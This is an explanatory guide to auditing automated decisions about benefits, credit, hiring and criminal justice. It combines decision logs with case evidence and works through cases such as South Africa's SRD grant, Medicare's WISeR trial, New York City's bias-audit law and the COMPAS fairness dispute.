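# Auditing high-stakes automated decisions with decision logs and case evidence

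## What the audit examines and why it uses two kinds of evidence

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or release from custody. An audit checks what such a system has done against a standard that existed beforehand, such as a statute, an eligibility rule or a published policy. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, defines auditing in much the same way and traces the word to the Latin for "a hearing". Roman auditors examined oral accounts, and auditors only later began to check written records too.

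A modern audit can use both written records and oral accounts. The written record is now a database with a row for every decision, so auditors can use statistics to describe the full set of decisions. The oral account is what a person says happened to them, which an auditor can check against documents. Combining the two takes more work than using either alone, but it is worthwhile because some errors cannot be detected from the database, and individual accounts, however well documented, cannot establish how common a problem is.

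### Which decisions count

A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects someone's income, work, home, health or liberty. For an audit, it counts as automated when software makes the decision or has a real influence on it. For example, a bank refuses a loan because a credit agency sent it a low score. A hiring manager interviews only the applicants a screening program shortlisted. A welfare agency stops a grant after a computer check of the claimant's bank account. A judge reads a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. All four decisions count as automated, even though the manager and the judge make the final choice themselves, as a loan officer at the bank often does.

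Lawmakers disagree about whether a system that only scores or recommends should count as making automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It relied on how lenders used the scores in practice, noting that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

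American states differ on how much a system must influence a decision before their rules cover it. A March 2024 draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered scores that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor. According to the agency's replies to public comments, the final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's governor signed a broader law in May 2026. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers scores, rankings and recommendations if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It applies to decisions about credit, employment and public benefits, but not criminal justice. It also exempts fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like the one Michigan's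 unemployment agency used when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud.

An auditor does better to start from the wide definition, because nobody knows how much a score influences decisions until someone measures it. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that people who examine suspected fraud for US federal agencies can over-rely on a risk score. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites research in which judges followed the advice of risk tools inconsistently, which may have let bias back in. Both happen, and the software's design does not determine which happens in a given office. The audit therefore has to follow a decision from the application, through the software and the staff, to the letter that the person receives. An audit that stops earlier can miss later discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues note that only 13 of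 more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring looked at job offers, and that substantial further discrimination occurred after the invitation to interview.

### Logs, files and reports

A decision log is the machine-readable record of every decision a system made or recommended, with the inputs, output, time and system version. A case file is everything an organisation holds on one decision: the application, the evidence, staff notes, letters and any appeal. A case report is one person's account of a decision, whether from the person affected, a representative or a member of staff.

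The log records every decision in one table, so an auditor can count refusals, compare groups and see whether the refusal rate jumped when a new version of the system went live. But the log holds only the fields someone chose to record, and a decision can be wrong even when every recorded field is correct.

This seems to have happened with South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with little or no income. To help test who qualifies, banks add up the money that enters an applicant's account in a month and tell the grants agency whether it exceeds R624. May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, reports the testimony of Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother who had received the grant since 2021. In January 2023 she learned that the bank check had found additional income. By her account, the only money she had received was R1,000 towards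 her mother's burial. An agency official told investigators that the program simply adds up incoming money and that the chance of error is small.

He may well be right about the sum. A log of this system would accurately record a total above R624 and a refusal, and no statistical test on those columns would identify the case as wrong. The mistake is treating the deposit as income. A funeral bill could show what the money was for, but a log of account totals has no field for that. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives other examples of deposits that the same test could count as income, such as a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

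A missing field can distort a whole system as well as individual cases. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US health algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have revealed little, because the model predicted costs well. Researchers found the fault by examining how ill the patients were. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

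Case evidence can show what happened to a person and often why, but not how often it happens. Sibya's testimony was one of 79 that two civil society organisations put before the High Court in Pretoria. Litigants gather statements in order to win, and 79 statements could come from a system that made a few hundred errors or one that made millions. For an error rate, the organisations relied on a 2021 estimate, which the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) sets out among their arguments. A research unit had suggested that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million of 13 million. The unit based this on the age of the government's unemployment data and how quickly people move in and out of work. That is a serious argument about outdated databases, but it is much less direct than checking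 a random sample of refusals.

The High Court ruled against the government in January 2025, and the state appealed. *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that at the hearing in August 2026, the organisations argued that a 99% rejection rate for appeals within the grant system showed systemic failure. On its own, that rate could equally come from a system that rarely makes mistakes. Their interpretation is more plausible because the rules barred new evidence on appeal, as the government conceded, and the High Court found that the appeals process repeated the same faulty checks. Someone would still have to review a sample of the rejected appeals to find out how many should have succeeded. The appeal court had not yet ruled on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

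The log also covers only people who applied. In April 2022 South Africa tightened the grant's criteria and made applications online-only. Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% both before and after, so an auditor who watched only that rate would have missed the drop.

### Who carries out the audit

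*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits by the auditor's tie to the organisation that developed the system. Internal audits are first-party, audits by paid contractors are second-party, and audits by bodies with no contract are third-party. For a system already in use, the auditor's tie to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, matters most. It also helps to distinguish regulators from other independent auditors, because the law often lets regulators demand records.

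A deployer that audits itself has immediate access to the whole log and every file, but it is judging its own work. A firm that the deployer hires is somewhat more independent and often more skilled, but it works for the organisation it is judging and usually relies on material that organisation provides. Mökander, drawing on the history of financial auditing, observes that professional audits of this kind aim to produce comfort. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits too. A legal requirement to audit does not solve these problems by itself. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, but Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that if the institution has already settled what the system is meant to achieve, a later audit can end up approving a policy that is itself unequal.

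Regulators and public auditors are best placed to combine the two kinds of evidence, as US bank examiners do when they compare a lender's mortgage statistics with individual loan files. Journalists, researchers and campaigners usually start with case reports and whatever figures are public, which can be enough to expose a problem. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Robinson and Bogen, found that many of the most notable examples of outside scrutiny involved investigative reporting and basic observation of a system's purpose, policies, inputs and outputs. But without the decision log, it is much harder for outsiders to estimate how often a system errs.

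Access to the deployer alone may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the dispute to the CJEU noted that the lender could not explain the score because it lacked the details, while SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. An auditor of that lender would have needed records from both companies.

### The example agency

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's automated system decides 100,000 claims a year and denies 20,000 of them. The claimants fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a characteristic protected by discrimination law.

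| | Claims | Denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60,000 | 10,200 | 17.0% |
| Group B | 40,000 | 9,800 | 24.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20.0% |

If the agency had denied group B at group A's rate, it would have denied 6,800 people in group B, 3,000 fewer than it did. These totals do not explain the difference. More people in group B may fail to meet the conditions, or the system may deny more people in group B who do meet them.

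The gap of 7.5 percentage points could result from disparate treatment or disparate impact, which discrimination law distinguishes, but it does not establish either. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The agency would be doing this if it demanded extra proof of income from claimants because they belonged to group B. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. A rule that counts every bank deposit as income could have a disparate impact if people in group B more often hold money for relatives and the agency has no good reason for using such a crude test.

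The auditors also use an automatic rule to mark denials in the log as doubtful, and it marks 4,000 of the 20,000. A mark is only a reason to check the denial. Some of the 4,000 will turn out to be correct, and some of the 16,000 unmarked denials may be wrong in a way the log does not record, as with the burial money. The auditors want to count wrong denials, meaning refusals that qualified reviewers reverse after reading the full file because the person was entitled. Until somebody reads the files, that number could be anything from zero to 20,000.

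The auditors first define in writing what counts as a wrong decision and request the log, the rules and the files. They analyse the log and list what it leaves out. They then randomly sample the marked and unmarked denials separately, and meanwhile collect case reports from claimants, representatives and staff. They try to confirm the main facts of each report with a source independent of the person who made it. Qualified reviewers decide the sampled cases afresh by applying the correct rules to the full file, a step called re-decision. The log's totals show how many denials each sampled case represents, so the auditors can use the re-decision results to estimate how many of all 20,000 denials were wrong. Before reporting a finding, they judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support it, since ordering the agency to reopen one claim requires much less proof than accusing it of discrimination.

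## Defining a wrong decision and obtaining the records

Auditors should write down what they will count as a wrong decision before they see any data. Different definitions can give very different error rates for the same denials, and an auditor who chooses one afterwards can, in good faith, pick the one that matches what they expected to find.

US health insurance shows how far the rates can diverge. Medicare is the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and some members get their cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* reports that about 12% of the plans' denials in 2023 were appealed, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. It also cites a 2022 inspector general's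 report that found 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's rules.

From these figures, a campaigner could cite an error rate of more than 80%, the share of contested denials that were overturned, and an insurer could cite about 10%, the share of all denials that were overturned on appeal (80% of 12%). The first rate covers only denials that someone thought worth contesting, and the second is calculated as if every uncontested denial were correct. The 13% figure comes from earlier denials, but it is closest to what an audit needs because it does not depend on who appealed.

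### What counts as wrong

A denial is wrong under the rules if the system applied a test that is not in the statute or policy, or misapplied one that is. It is wrong on the facts if the system applied the right test to false information. A decision can also be unfairly made, whatever its outcome, if the organisation gave the person no notice, no reasons or no usable appeal. Unfairness between groups is a pattern across many decisions, so no single file can establish it.

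Four denials at the invented benefits agency from the previous section show how a decision can be wrong under one definition and right under another. The agency's auditors chose the test in the last column, which is whether the full file shows that the person was entitled to benefits.

| What happened | Wrong under the rules | Wrong on the facts | Unfairly made | Wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
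| The system counted a burial contribution as income | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An old payroll record showed a job the claimant had left | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Income was over the limit, but the letter gave no reason | No | No | Yes | No |
| The agency requested payslips at an old address, then ignored them when the claimant sent them with an appeal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An auditor who checks only whether the system applied the rules properly to the data it held will find one error among the four denials. Reviewers who read the full files will find three, and all four denials have some fault. The payslip denial was correct on the papers the agency held on the day of the decision, and is wrong only if reviewers count the evidence that arrived with the appeal. The example agency's auditors count it because the appeal is part of the case file. They record unfairly made decisions separately,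 since the remedy may be a proper letter and a new chance to appeal rather than a payment.

Fairness between groups needs an equally exact definition. Suppose 10% of the agency's denials were wrong in each group, which would be 1,020 wrong denials in group A and 980 in group B. The groups are equal by this measure. But group A made 60,000 claims and group B made 40,000, so the agency would have wrongly denied 1.7% of group A's claims and 2.45% of group B's. A claimant in group B would be about 1.4 times as likely to be wrongly denied. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor who has not chosen between them in advance can report either equality or a large gap from the same files.

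The auditors must also specify which decision they are auditing, over what period and for which people. A claim may pass through a bank check, an officer's review and an appeal, each with its own errors. If the auditors select cases by application date and stop at the end of the year, they will miss claims that are still undecided. They also need a rule for withdrawn claims, claims that nobody answered, and repeat claims by one person. The example agency's auditors take the first decision on each of the 100,000 claims decided in one calendar year and look for wrong denials among the 20,000 refusals, so they will not find people whom the agency wrongly paid. If the definition does not work on the early files, the auditors can change it, but they should date the change and report the result under the old definition too.

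### What the records should contain

These definitions determine what the auditors need from the decision log.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | Which case file belongs to this entry? |
| Inputs as they stood at the time | What information did the system use? |
| Score | How close was the case to the line? |
| Threshold | Where was the line that day? |
| System version | Did errors begin with a particular update? |
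| Human changes | Who altered the result, when, and in which direction? |
| Letter sent | When did the person receive a decision, and with what reasons? |
| Appeal and outcome | Did anyone challenge the decision, and what happened? |

Organisations can easily make mistakes when logging a decision's inputs. Many systems look up a person's income or employment in a database that other staff keep updating, so the log has to store a copy of the value the system used. If it stores only a reference to the database, an auditor who follows that reference a year later will see the corrected value and conclude that the system made an inexplicable mistake, or will miss that the data was out of date.

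Even a log with all these fields cannot explain some errors, because it starts after the choices that caused them. In the South African grant described earlier, the system counted the burial contribution as income because someone had decided, before it processed any claims, to treat money entering an account as income. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a framework that covers such choices. They call a process reviewable if its records let an outsider examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They model the framework on English administrative law, under which judges review how a public body reached its decision, from what came before the decision to its effects.

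An audit needs records of the system's commissioning, design, choice of training data and testing, and of each decision, its consequences and any later investigation. The records have to cover what people did as well as what the software did. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people who use it, whereas much research on accountability focuses on explaining the model. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where staff don't think to record something that a reviewer will later need.

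The framework could lead organisations to record everything, but Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide a process as effectively as too little. Someone auditing denials may learn more from a short note on who chose the income test and what alternatives they rejected than from gigabytes of server records.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

As of December 2026, European Union law does not yet require most organisations to keep such a log. The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, but legislators have postponed these duties. Article 12 will require the systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 will require providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep those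 logs for at least six months (Mishcon, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 will require deployers to do the same with logs under their control, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*).

These three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published in July on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the ones above. For systems already in use by then, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. Other existing systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before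 the deadline may keep selling that model, unchanged, without the new obligations.

Even when these duties apply, they will not guarantee an auditable log. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A benefits system must record events relevant to risks and monitoring, but the article does not mention thresholds, letters or appeals. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If the example agency kept its log for only that long and claims arrived evenly, auditors who came at the end of the year would find about 50,000 of the 100,000 decisions.

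Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision has a right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not listed in the postponement, so it falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026 in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Its practical force is less certain because it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole regulation, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 does not apply to those systems. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited effect beside the equivalent one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

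California already has a stronger retention rule for hiring. Since 1 October 2025, section 11013 of title 2 of the California Code of Regulations has required employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years after the record is made or the personnel action is taken, whichever is later. This data includes the tool's inputs and outputs, and the data the developer used to customise it for that employer. The rule covers only existing data and does not require employers to create the fields in the table above. New York City's bias-audit law, covered in a later section, deals with comparing groups rather than keeping case records.

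### Routes to the records

Auditors need to obtain logs in a form they can use. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how much the form matters by simulating audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. In each, an auditor tried to estimate how the model's results differed between groups, using summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Estimating such differences is one of the simplest tasks in auditing, but removing or disguising details to protect privacy could greatly increase the errors in estimates from individual records.

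Zaccour and colleagues observe that auditors mostly get data on the audited organisation's terms, which can mean small samples, missing variables or no individual records. Organisations have legitimate reasons to protect people's data, and some also want to protect trade secrets, but an organisation can appear cooperative while releasing data too poor to reveal a disparity. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, disputed the racial disparities that the news organisation ProPublica found in it. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to poor access to data.

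Summary statistics protect privacy better and can be enough for comparing groups, but they cannot be traced to individual case files. An auditor who will read those files needs individual records with identifiers, and usually has to accept strict conditions in return, such as working on the deployer's premises.

Regulators have the strongest claim to such records. Under the AI Act's amended Article 77, equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, such as those embedded in very large online platforms. For these systems, its inspectors can enter premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also order a company to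 retain data, which matters when a log may be deleted after six months. However, Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may lack the resources for audits they are legally entitled to conduct.

A contract can give an auditor just as much access, and faster, but only if the deployer has chosen to let that auditor in. It binds only the organisations that signed it. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. An agency that buys a decision system should therefore use the purchase contract to require the log and give auditors the right to see it.

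Outsiders have slower ways to obtain records. Parties to a lawsuit can ask the court to order disclosure of documents relevant to the dispute, sometimes including individual records, but a judge may forbid them to publish what they receive. People without a legal claim can use freedom of information laws, which mostly cover public bodies and only documents that already exist. People can also request their own data, for example under the GDPR in the EU. This may produce a nearly complete case file, which is excellent for checking one person's account, but files from a few hundred volunteers are not a random sample.

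### What a lawsuit revealed about Medicare's AI trial

A recent American case shows what a freedom of information suit can produce. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation. Under the trial, doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services must ask first, and private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. A human clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay, but they lose that share if an appeal reverses the denial.

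In a request dated 29 January (*FOIA Request*, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for the contracts, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy and bias. EFF sued in March. According to Courthouse News, it alleged that CMS had missed its deadlines and sent nothing. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages on 8 September, more than seven months after the request. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reported over 800 more on 27 October.

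The records are strong evidence that companies handled many requests unfairly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. In Washington state, doctors complained that letters were blank or incomplete. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility for its backlog. The Arizona company said that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. That may be true, but a patient who receives no letter has nothing to appeal.

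The same records are much weaker evidence of wrong denials. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high denial rate could reflect bad decisions or the waste that the trial was meant to find. Only the patients' files could show which, and as Hanson points out, the letters do not show how individual patients fared. The records also show little about how the AI works.

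An auditor has to define carefully which requests to count. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and a count of wrong denials would have missed it during that time. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate reflects those automatic approvals rather than the AI's decisions. An auditor could discover this from a log only if the log recorded which version of the system, if any, had examined each request.

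### Testing the log

Auditors who obtain a log should test it before calculating anything from it. They should trace a random sample of case files to the log to find missing decisions, and a random sample of log entries to the case files to find entries that are wrong or have no matching file. They need both checks because a sample drawn from the log can't include decisions that the log omits.

Auditors have to draw the sample of case files from a list that does not depend on the log, such as the post room's record of letters, the appeals register or the archive's own index. For each file, they check whether the log has an entry and whether its date, inputs and result match the documents. For each log entry, they check that the file exists and that the person received the decision the log records. If they can still run the old version of the system, they can also feed it the logged inputs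 and see whether it produces the logged score.

A small sample can miss a gap in the log that affects hundreds of people. If 3% of the example agency's denial files had no log entry, a random sample of 100 files would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). So if the auditors find log entries for all 100 files, a gap larger than 3% is unlikely, but at an agency with 20,000 denials, a 3% gap would affect about 600 people. To make a gap larger than 1%, or about 200 people, equally unlikely, the auditors would need a sample of about 300 files, all with log entries.

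Auditors should count the blanks in every field and compare the log's totals with independent ones, such as the number of denial letters posted or appeals received. The pattern of what is missing matters as much as the amount. If 2% of entries lack a score and are scattered across the year, the auditors can probably carry on and report the gap. If the same 2% all come from one office, or from the week after an update, they may be the decisions that most need checking, and the auditors should get the files before trusting any total that leaves those decisions out.

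## Analysing the log and finding what it leaves out

Once the log has passed these checks, auditors can use it to compare how the system treated different groups. At the invented benefits agency, the system approved 83% of group A's claims (49,800 of 60,000) and 75.5% of group B's (30,200 of 40,000). How alarming that gap looks depends a good deal on which calculation the auditors choose.

### Comparing rates between groups

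The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B it is 75.5 / 83, or 0.91. In employment cases, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) itself calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An auditor who borrowed the rule for benefits would pass the example agency, since 0.91 is well above 0.8.

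The gap between the groups looks larger when measured by denials. The system denied 24.5% of group B's claims and 17% of group A's, so it denied group B's claims 1.44 times as often. Both ratios are correct, but the approval ratio changes little when most people are approved. The four-fifths rule uses that ratio, so it allows larger percentage-point gaps when most people succeed than when few do. The agency could have denied 33.6% of group B's claims, nearly twice group A's rate, and still met the rule. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails it with a ratio of 0.75, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

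A significance test asks whether chance could have produced the gap. Suppose the system denied 20% of claims without regard to group. The two groups' rates would still differ slightly, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives

z = (0.245 − 0.170) / √[0.20 × 0.80 × (1/60,000 + 1/40,000)] ≈ 0.075 / 0.00258 ≈ 29

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty, and essentially never produces a gap of 29. The formula assumes that claims are independent, which isn't quite true, since one faulty update can cause thousands of refusals at once. The auditors should therefore conclude that the gap is far larger than chance would produce, but not treat 29 as a precise measurement.

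The test also depends heavily on the number of claims. With 60 claims from group A and 40 from group B, the same two rates would be only 0.9 standard errors apart, and the auditors couldn't rule out chance. So they should also report the size of the gap, which is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.0 to 8.0. The auditors now know that the system denied group B more often and that chance doesn't explain the difference, but they don't yet know whether any of the 9,800 people it denied in group B were entitled to benefits.

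### What New York City makes auditors compute

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess job candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must publish a summary of the results. The law does not require them to act on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

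For a tool that scores candidates, the "scoring rate" is the share of a group that scored above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. A tool could place equal shares of men and women in the top half and still fill the top 5% mostly with men. If an employer interviewed only the top 5%, the audit would miss this disparity. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs, so an employer's published audit may show little about its own hiring.

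Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They combined the results of 116 audits from 44 reports into one dataset. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so some of the reassuring results meant very little.

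Missing data was the commonest problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them:

lowest rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (known applicants + unknown)

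Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 / 120 and the ratio 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found a worst case below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that the worst-case assumption is extreme. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many passes uncertain.

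An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), tested what a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. "Null compliance" is the study's term for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Neither study examined the city's enforcement, which a later section covers through a state audit.

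Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. (The paper elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match that count, but both figures are high.) This conflicts with the later study's 53% less than it seems to, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in that 53%. But there is good reason to doubt that either sample represents hiring software in general. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with bad results have a motive to withhold them, since a published low ratio could help someone sue.

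Both studies also found that the law leaves out small groups. An auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion has a statistical basis, because chance affects the rates of small groups more. If a minority made 200 claims at the example agency, chance alone could move its denial rate about 5.5 points above or below the overall 20%, so the system could deny a quarter of the group's claims without a test detecting a difference. But 20% of 200 claims is only 40 denials, and the auditors could read all 40 files.

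### Allowing for legitimate differences

A gap in rates may have an innocent explanation, such as more people in group B having incomes over the limit. Auditors usually test such explanations with a regression, a model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the result when the others stay the same. For yes-or-no decisions, the common form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bG + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

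Here p is the probability of denial, p / (1 − p) is the odds of denial, G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and each x is a factor that the rules allow the agency to consider, such as income or household size. With no x in the model, the regression gives only the raw gap. Group B's odds of denial are 0.245 / 0.755 and group A's are 0.17 / 0.83, so the ratio of B's odds to A's is 1.58. The auditors then add the legitimate factors. If the ratio falls to about 1, those factors account for the gap, at least as the log records them.

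That qualification matters at the example agency because the system counts burial contributions and money held for relatives as income. If people in group B receive more such deposits, the log will show higher incomes for them. A regression that controls for logged income could then make the whole gap disappear by treating the system's mistake as a legitimate reason for denial. The auditors would conclude that the agency had treated equally poor people equally, when the system had wrongly recorded some of them as better off.

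Researchers have disagreed about the same problem in criminal justice. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2018), in *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems*, describe a study by Skeem and Lowenkamp of a risk tool for federal offenders. Black offenders received higher average scores, which Skeem and Lowenkamp attributed to differences in criminal history. They treated that history as a genuine link between race and future arrest, not a stand-in for race. Someone who thinks the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct will not accept controlling for criminal history, and data on scores and arrests cannot resolve that disagreement. An auditor should run the regression with and without any such factor and report both results.

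The model's results can also be wrong if the log omits a factor that affected decisions. If officers refuse claims because applicants did not return a form, and the log has no field for the form, the model may attribute those refusals to group membership. It may also understate unfavourable treatment of group B if that group's claims were stronger in a way that nobody recorded. US bank examiners have found factors in loan files that their regressions had omitted, as a later section describes.

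### How one dataset produced opposite verdicts

Regression can help explain which people the system denied, but to measure errors the auditors need to know what the right decision was. They can then calculate the false negative rate, which at a benefits agency is the share of entitled people the system refused, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unentitled people it approved. If the system gives scores, they can also check its calibration, which means how well the scores match actual outcomes. If a calibrated tool gives a thousand people a 30% risk of missing a payment, about 300 of them should miss one, and the rate should be about 30% within each group.

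These measures can conflict, and the best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool used by American courts and prisons. In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive was therefore a person with such a score who did not reoffend, an error that harms the defendant. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the false positive rate was 44.85% for Black defendants and 23.45% for white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. It considered a tool fair if people in the same risk category reoffend at similar rates whatever their race.

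Both sides could be right about the numbers. In the following invented example, a tool meets Northpointe's standard exactly and also identifies the same share of future reoffenders in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and reoffended | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk and did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
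| Share of high-risk people who reoffended | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders rated high risk | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The false positive rates differ because the groups reoffend at different rates. In general,

false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

where r is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high-risk people who do, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. If r differs between two groups, v and s can't both be equal without the false positive rates differing, unless the tool makes no false positive errors or finds no reoffenders at all. A better-designed tool can shrink the difference, but no tool that makes mistakes can satisfy all three standards at once.

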